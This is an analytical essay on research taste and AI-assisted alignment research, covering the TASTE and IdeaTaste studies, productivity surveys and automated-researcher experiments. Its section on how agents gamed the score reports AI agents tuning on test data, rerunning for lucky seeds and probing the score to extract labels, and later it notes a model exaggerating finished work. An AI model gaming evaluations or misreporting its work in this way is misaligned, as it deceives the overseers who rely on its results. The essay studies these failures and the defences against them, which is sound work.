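Problem choice is harder to test because no score measures whether a question was worth asking. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues relied instead on the opinions of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals for them to judge, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety system's designers had not thought to test. One proposal for answering it was to measure whether an AI system attacks more successfully when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

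Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, considering both the problem and the approach. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair, who had not been part of that researcher's discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
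|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Baig and colleagues report a rise from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all judgements before discussion, while the second covers only those that researchers were sure of afterwards, about a fifth of the comparisons. Among confident judgements alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. With only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, this difference could easily be chance.

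Researchers agreed more when the difference in quality seemed large. The estimated 77% agreement on the final 92 pairs is therefore partly a result of requiring the scores in each pair to differ by at least two points. Few people had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate often compares one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, according to Baig and colleagues' summary.

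The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models tended to do so even when given the same instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' agreement with the researchers on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore seems to come from a specific bias that developers may be able to correct.

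A reader of the LessWrong post by Baig and colleagues objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. A member of the team replied that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either people or models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

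### What near-chance agreement implies

If experienced researchers barely agree on which proposals are good, it may seem odd to call research taste a skill, let alone a scarce one. But agreement is a poor guide to ability. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

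p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then means that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, agreement of 68% means about 80%, and agreement of 77% means about 87%. These figures are only illustrative, because researchers who share a mistaken belief will agree more often than the formula predicts.

Suppose taste is rare, so that nine researchers in ten choose at random and the tenth is right 90% of the time. The average chance of being right is then 54%. Two researchers picked at random will agree about 50.3% of the time, so a survey of opinions would look almost the same in a field with a few excellent judges as in a field with none.

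Low agreement is therefore compatible with taste being scarce, but it suggests that taste is hard to recognise. An organisation that asks its staff which proposals are best will get nearly random answers unless it already knows whose judgement to trust.

TASTE may make the problem look worse than it is. One model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues filtered them for quality, so the two proposals in many pairs may have been about equally good. Recordings of the discussions also show that some disagreements were trivial. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found it confusing. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and an experiment could settle some of those disputes. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, which is harder to resolve.

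Employers also see more of a candidate than one proposal. On MATS's test of research taste, mentors ranked 47% of the applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them, according to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* Assessors therefore agree to some extent about who has taste.

Other researchers treat taste as personal. *TIGER* (2026) defines it as an individual researcher's preferences among ideas for the same request, and uses each researcher's ratings to tailor new ideas to them. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes which of two plausible directions a model prefers, without treating either as correct. On this view, an employer who can't find anyone with good taste may just be looking for someone who shares their taste.

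### Proposals compared with a year of papers

Research proposals can also be judged against a community's published work. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They checked how closely the proposals matched papers that people published in those areas in 2026. For comparison, they also measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another.

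On average, the models reached 26% of this human level for the literature they cited and 18% for the ideas they proposed. When Zhong and colleagues made some sets of proposals up to 17 times larger, the match rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

The models found a field's problems far more often than its solutions. In one example, the problem was that a type of language model has to keep loading parts of itself into memory. The solution in a 2026 paper was to retrain the model to reuse parts it had already loaded. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need next. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in turning a problem into a concrete approach. But human papers also share problems more often than approaches, because approaches are more specific. After allowing for this, Llama 4 Scout, one of the two models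 they analysed in detail, did about equally badly at finding problems and approaches.

This seems to contradict TasteVal, where the best models outdid experts at designing experiments. But TasteVal's participants learned from one experiment before designing the next, while the models in IdeaTaste had to plan without running anything. Zhong and colleagues also used mostly small or inexpensive models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

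Matching other people's papers is also a doubtful sign of good taste. Eleven reviewers rated a sample of proposals and papers without being told which were which. Llama 4 Scout had matched the most human ideas, but its proposals received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, against 49.5 for the human papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had matched very few, yet reviewers gave its proposals 46.9 overall and rated them above the papers for soundness and contribution. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so these ratings are rough.

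The same review gives some support to Zhong and colleagues' view that the unmatched proposals were not overlooked opportunities. Reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed less often than those that matched a paper. But reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which could have influenced their ratings. The published papers also had an advantage because they described projects that had already worked well enough to publish.

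TASTE and IdeaTaste both judge problem choice by what other researchers prefer or do. If Wentworth is right that most of the field avoids the hard problems, someone with excellent judgement could do badly on both. A better test would record people's choices and check several years later which questions proved useful. Until someone does that, the claim that good problem choice is the scarcest input will depend mainly on testimony and case histories. The two existing tests suggest that experienced researchers have trouble recognising good choices in advance, but they don't refute that claim.

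### How much better the best researchers are

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that a researcher three standard deviations above the median, or roughly the best in 700, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. In the model, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55, the cube root of 3.7, so someone better than 84% of researchers would have about 1.55 times the median taste, and someone better than 98% would have about 2.4 times.

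The evidence for this is thin. Answers to a survey of 12 people roughly fit the model's assumption of a constant factor, but the developers warned readers not to rely on the survey. Only some of the model's other numbers rest on data, and the developers call the rest intuitive guesses.

Even if the 3.7 figure is right, the value of such a person depends on how many others follow their judgement. The model averages taste over everyone in a laboratory. Replacing one of 300 median researchers with someone who has 3.7 times the taste raises the average by 2.7/300, or 0.9%. If that person instead chose the experiments for all 300, the laboratory could come close to using its computing power 3.7 times as well. When a reader raised this problem, the developers said they had meant to replace the simple average but had run out of time.

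Researchers' pay varies much more than these estimates of taste. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for the most sought-after people in industry. A researcher who is only modestly better than others could still justify very high pay at a company that spends enough on computing, because someone whose choices save 5% of a $1 billion budget saves $50 million. Epoch AI considers it naive to explain the pay gap by saying that the highest-paid researchers are simply far better, perhaps because of their taste.

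### Taste when computing power is short

On TasteVal's measure, doubling a researcher's taste halves the computing power needed to get a result. A TasteVal attempt uses up to 40 processor-hours at $2.50 each, or $100, so doubling taste saves at most $50 and some waiting time. For a project that trains ten models at $35,000 each, the price Tice and colleagues paid, the same improvement saves $175,000. Taste is therefore worth more to groups that run expensive experiments.

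Research taste also matters more when a group can't buy all the computing power it wants. Suppose a team has 20 ideas ready to run, four of them good, and every experiment needs the same amount of computing power.

| Experiments the team can run | Good results from random choices | Good results from perfect choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 |

Choosing well adds nothing when a team has enough computing power to try all 20 ideas, but it produces five times as many good results when the team can try only four. In practice, a team with more computing power would probably also try more ideas or run bigger experiments, so its choices would usually still matter.

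The same arithmetic supports Africa's view that judgement becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. Suppose the team can run ten experiments, and better engineering doubles the number of ideas ready to run from 20 to 40, and the number of good ones from four to eight. A team that chooses at random still gets two good results on average, because its computing power still limits it to ten experiments, while a team that chooses perfectly now gets eight instead of four.

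## What changed when AI took over most of the coding

AI systems have made research code much easier to produce since 2025. If a shortage of engineers was the binding constraint on alignment research, useful results should have increased sharply. Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team at Anthropic wrote most of its research code by hand at the beginning of 2025. By the time of the essay, Claude was writing almost all of it and doing most of the transcript reading. Claude could also run standard jobs, such as fine-tuning a model, mostly on its own.

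Leike says his team spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions based on taste. He expects automated engineering to let researchers get much more done even if nobody can automate the harder parts of taste. But those decisions can still have a large effect on the value of the work, because a team might choose its problem in an afternoon and then spend six months on it.

### What managers would give up

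In a footnote, *Alignment is not solved* reports an informal poll from around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Managers of alignment teams were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If a manager is indifferent between a full team without AI and a team smaller by a fraction h with it, and output is proportional to staff, then AI multiplies each person's output by

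g = 1 / (1 − h)

which is 1.11 for a 10% cut and 1.33 for a 25% cut. These are modest gains for a team whose code is almost all written by AI. If coding had been half of the work and nothing else had changed speed, Amdahl's law implies that coding became only 1.25 to 2 times as fast. That is plausible, because somebody still has to tell Claude what to build and check what it has built.

The poll is weak evidence, however. Leike doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of managers who answered. A manager who would give up 25% of the team might have given up more if pressed, and one who refused may just have wanted to keep their colleagues. The models have also improved a lot since then.

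Measuring the gain in terms of staff creates another problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes between making everyone work faster and hiring more people. Doubling everyone's speed is worth much more than doubling the number of people, since experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones and larger teams have to coordinate. If output grew only as the square root of staff, for example, losing 25% of a team would reduce its output by 13%, and the managers' answers would imply gains of only 1.05 to 1.15 times.

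### Measured and reported gains

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning AI tools at random. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two such experiments with experienced open-source programmers. In each, the programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In the early 2025 experiment, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI.

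The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also taken part in the first experiment, AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with a 95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the 47 newcomers, it reduced the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. These estimates correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include no effect.

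METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. So the experiment tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most. Some people also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record.

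METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, about their gains from AI between February and April 2026. It asked how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and separately how much AI increased the value of their work. The median reported gain was 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project didn't need one.

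Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. The calculation used for Leike's poll would convert this to a 1.41-times gain, but METR considers the answer weak evidence because employers get most of the benefit of their employees' extra output. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's staff, who knew that programmers in the first experiment had overestimated their gains, reported the lowest increases in value.

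Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic found an average self-reported productivity boost of about 50%. A comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes a later survey of 16 staff, whose estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

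| Evidence | Period | People | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment | From August 2025 | 57 programmers | 1.04 to 1.22 times the speed, both uncertain |
| Leike's poll | November 2025 | Anthropic alignment managers, number unknown | 1.11 to 1.33 times the output, if output is proportional to staff |
| METR's survey | February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times the value; 3 times the speed |
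| Anthropic's poll | March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 times the output |

The later figures are higher partly because the tools improved, but the groups and questions also differ. Only Leike's poll was specifically about alignment teams.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic also counts code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic, which warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies for research. In his simplest model, research output is

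Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code a researcher produces, O is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With β at one half and no change in O, eight times the code gives √8, or 2.83 times the research.

The answer hardly changes if code is a poor substitute for other research work. In that case, researchers would have spent less time coding as it got faster, so coding would have to be much more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code. In one version of Kwa's model, coding is 23 times as fast and the total gain is 2.75.

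More importantly, a line of AI-written code may be worth less than a line written by hand. AI may use more lines for the same result, and people may ask it for things they barely need. Kwa's central estimate, which others at METR dispute, is about 2.5 times the research output. This is a large gain and suggests that engineering took up a lot of valuable research time, but it is far smaller than the increase in code.

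Research progress rises less than researchers' output, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research proposes that progress in AI research grows roughly as

S^0.55 × K^0.45

where S is how fast the staff work and K is the computing power for experiments. If S rises 2.5-fold and K stays the same, progress becomes only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponents are educated guesses. Anthropic, in its system card for Mythos Preview, likewise estimated that the fourfold gain staff reported had raised its overall rate of progress less than twofold. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, still found no sustained doubling due to AI, though the company was seeing early signs of a possible acceleration.

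These models describe AI development in general. An alignment team that runs small experiments may spend less time waiting for processors and so gain more from fast coding, but a team that spends most of its time working out what to measure would gain less.

Other shortages appeared at Anthropic, as one would expect if engineering had been scarce. Human code review became a bottleneck, and staff with AI tools came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. The employers MATS interviewed had already noticed that senior engineers got more from these tools because they could recognise bad code.

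But the models were also beginning to help with experimental taste, so easier engineering cannot explain the whole gain in output. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and had various models suggest a next step. A judge that had seen how the session ended rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

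### Nine agents on one measurable problem

Automated alignment researchers (AARs) go much further. They are AI agents that propose, code and run their own experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave AARs the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. People may one day face a similar problem when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

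The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to decide which of two chat answers people preferred. Wen and colleagues scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score here is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score was 80%, a student at 64.6% would have a PGR of 0.23, and one at 79.4% would have a PGR of 0.97.

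Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then started from the code for these methods and reached 0.97 in five more days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The agents shared their findings in a forum and could copy one another's code. They worked best without a fixed procedure. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a sequence of steps, the agents went straight to full experiments without first testing whether an idea's main assumption held.

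One of the better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong. Suppose that the teacher prefers answer A, and that its labels are right 70% of the time on questions like this one. If the strong model, before any training, gives A only a 20% chance of being better, Bayes' rule combines the two opinions as

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

so the method now leans towards B. If the strong model had given A a 45% chance, the result would be 0.66, and the method would still favour the teacher's answer. The student trains on these corrected labels, and the method then uses the student's predictions to improve them further.

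Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. Much as in the second example, Sonnet's untrained preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the production test as using the most effective method, but the paper identifies that method as the one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking Sonnet for its preferences would have helped, so this single trial doesn't show that the agents' methods can't work at scale.

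The agents' best method carried over to new tasks with the same small models. Anthropic reports that it reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second method Anthropic tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

### How the agents gamed the score

The 0.97 probably overstates how good the agents' methods were. The agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some trained the same model many times from different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score highest.

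The agents also found ways to avoid the problem. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked. An agent could also extract a correct label by changing its prediction for a single question and checking whether the PGR rose or fell.

Wen and colleagues had tried hard to prevent this. For instance, they had balanced correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty, so that an agent couldn't use difficulty to guess the answer. None of them predicted the tricks the agents found. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten in hundreds of hours. They recommend testing every discovered method on entirely new data, as they did with mathematics and code.

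The agents did a great deal of engineering and contributed many ideas, but people still had to notice which high scores were meaningless. People also chose the problem, partly because it has an objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

### Thirty human ideas against an automated search

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, the more practical job of training faults out of small open models. Five agents at a time worked on one of ten faults, such as flattering users, lying under pressure or giving in to jailbreaks. Four other agents had first surveyed the published methods for them. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one processor, and the agents had up to 48 hours.

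A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five tests of the fault, so a method that closed 50% of the gap to a perfect score on one test, 40% on another and none on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper about at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours each and could use AI to search for papers and help write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and ran the training from three random starting points.

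The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. But on three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents could read every earlier score. A human idea that failed on one test might have needed only a small change.

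The agents also benefited from more attempts. Their result for each fault was the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas. Even if all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about 1.0. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the study as a direct contest, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have produced stronger ideas.

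The faults also shrank on tests the agents had never optimised for. The top method for each fault beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Luck is a less likely explanation for these results.

Cost is a clearer advantage. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding processors. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, the same as 6.4 hours of one person's time. The difference was much smaller in the earlier experiment, where the agents also needed more computing power. Two people working seven eight-hour days at $150 an hour would have cost $16,800, close to the agents' $18,000, so the main gain there was the agents' better score.

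In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This result is much more encouraging than the trial on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

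### Whether people still need to set the direction

The two experiments seem to give conflicting evidence on the value of guidance. Wen and colleagues gave each of their nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. These agents improved faster and reached a higher PGR than nine agents without directions. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, but their PGR still reached almost three times the human baseline.

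Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a specific human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The directions in the first experiment most likely helped by making the agents different from one another, not because the humans who wrote them knew which approach would work. Wen and colleagues gave no agent a promising direction that they withheld from the rest, so their comparison provides little evidence about the quality of human judgement. Results were much worse when they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice, and committing to them early wasted computing power.

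In the second experiment, the agents already had a survey of published methods, which gave them much of the expertise the human researchers might have offered. The best human method and the best AI method for reducing deception both trained a model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. The agents also tended to settle on one approach. For flattery, 98% of their methods followed the same 2023 paper, yet their scores kept improving. Concentrating on a few approaches does little harm if the literature already contains a good one. Weak-to-strong supervision had no such well-tested solution, so trying a wider range of approaches was more useful there.

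The newer model may also have needed less help. Chen and colleagues told their agents they could abandon a human idea if something else clearly worked better, so a bad idea could do only limited damage, and a good one might have saved the agents only a little time.

This is fairly strong evidence that human experimental taste is no longer scarce for problems with a quick and reliable score, and it agrees with the results of TasteVal. It is much weaker evidence about problem choice, because people decided that weak-to-strong supervision was worth studying and chose the ten faults. Models have also done much worse on TASTE, which comes closer to testing that kind of choice.

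Wen and colleagues doubt that taste is needed if it is judged only by results, since enough different attempts might do as well. Anthropic likewise suggests that many inexpensive experiments could make up for weaker taste. This can work when there is a reliable score, because a failed experiment wastes little and the score shows which ones succeeded. Without such a score, running ten times as many experiments leaves a team with ten times as many results to interpret.

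### Evaluation as the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can keep improving for a long time without learning to exploit them. Yet they began by saying that their field had far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. This supports a version of Andy Jones's complaint, although they now expect computing power to do much of the work of the missing researchers.

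Their experience supports the claim about evaluation. The agents needed no help to write code, and the most serious problems came from what the score rewarded. Chen and colleagues designed their evaluation with some of those problems in mind. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they couldn't work out individual answers. The separate benchmark was stored under another user account that the agents had no permission to read, and an AI monitor checked their code before training. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agents only repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the cases produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

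Better design probably deserves some of the credit, although the experiments used different tasks and models. That design took ordinary systems work, such as separating user accounts, and judgement about which tests really measure deception. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from a model. When they let agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

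Their check on general abilities still used too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. On all ten faults, the winning methods therefore passed the check even though they reduced the models' ability to follow detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. More questions would catch smaller losses, but someone first has to decide how much lost ability is acceptable in exchange for a safer model.

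Evaluation design therefore looks like a real constraint on this kind of work, and much of it is experimental taste. It resembles turning a vague concern into a precise question, which Africa expected AI to speed up far less than coding. But neither experiment compared spending on better evaluations with spending the same amount on computing power or staff, so they don't show that evaluation is the binding constraint. Wen and colleagues' failure on Sonnet 4 had a different cause, since the score seems to have worked but the method didn't.

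Models may also take over some of the design. Anthropic already measures the alignment of its models mainly with automated audits like Petri's. Leike calls this a very imperfect measure but the best one available.

### Alignment work without a good score

Leike's account suggests that AI coding has helped some alignment problems much more than others. Between May and November 2025, Anthropic's models improved considerably on the automated audits. Earlier models had shown a tendency in tests to take harmful actions while working as agents. That tendency fell to essentially zero after some fairly simple additions to training. During the same year, his team also spent a good deal of effort on supervising AI on hard tasks with no clear right answer, but it made little progress and doesn't really know why.

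Both kinds of work had access to the same coding tools. The second kind may simply be harder, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but more programmers probably wouldn't have helped with it. Leike's best guess is that reasoning didn't help on the tasks for which his team had reliable labels, which would be a problem with the choice of test.

Such tasks also make automated research riskier. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others (2026) that an automated researcher can be dangerous on work that people supervise badly, because they misjudge the work and miss its errors. A benchmark that measures the right thing lets fewer errors through, but no benchmark exists for faults that nobody has studied because they are new or too rare in today's models.

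A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* adds that many copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a flaw 20% of the time. Three independent reviewers will all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it 20% of the time. Human science relies partly on groups that work separately and criticise one another, and a field that hands its work to one family of models could lose that protection.

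The commenter also doubts that people can solve this by checking only the parts of a project that need judgement. An agent writing a new codebase makes dozens of small choices about what to plot or which result to report, and any of them might mislead readers. Anthropic reports similar faults in Mythos 5.1, which often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how much it has finished and fails to verify important claims. Using models from several developers would make shared errors less likely, although those models often learn from similar data.

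Slow feedback is a more practical obstacle. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, five agents with half-hour training runs could train at most 480 models in 48 hours, and only if they spent no time thinking or testing. If a fault appeared only after an AI system had worked for two days, the same agents could test five systems in that time. Chen and colleagues expect the harder alignment failures to be closer to this second case, and worry that alignment will progress more slowly than abilities that are easier to test. More processors would allow more tests at once, but each would still take two days.

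Leike's reply to the general worry is that people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves and trustworthy enough to continue the work, rather than align a superhuman system directly. He argues that they should be able to read and understand its work, since it would be in their own field and at about their own level. He suggests training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many things and repeating the most interesting results to see if they hold up.

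This plan is reasonable for errors that people can recognise once they see them. Wen and colleagues found that checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. Repeating an experiment also exposes lucky results, but it doesn't help when every repetition measures the wrong thing.
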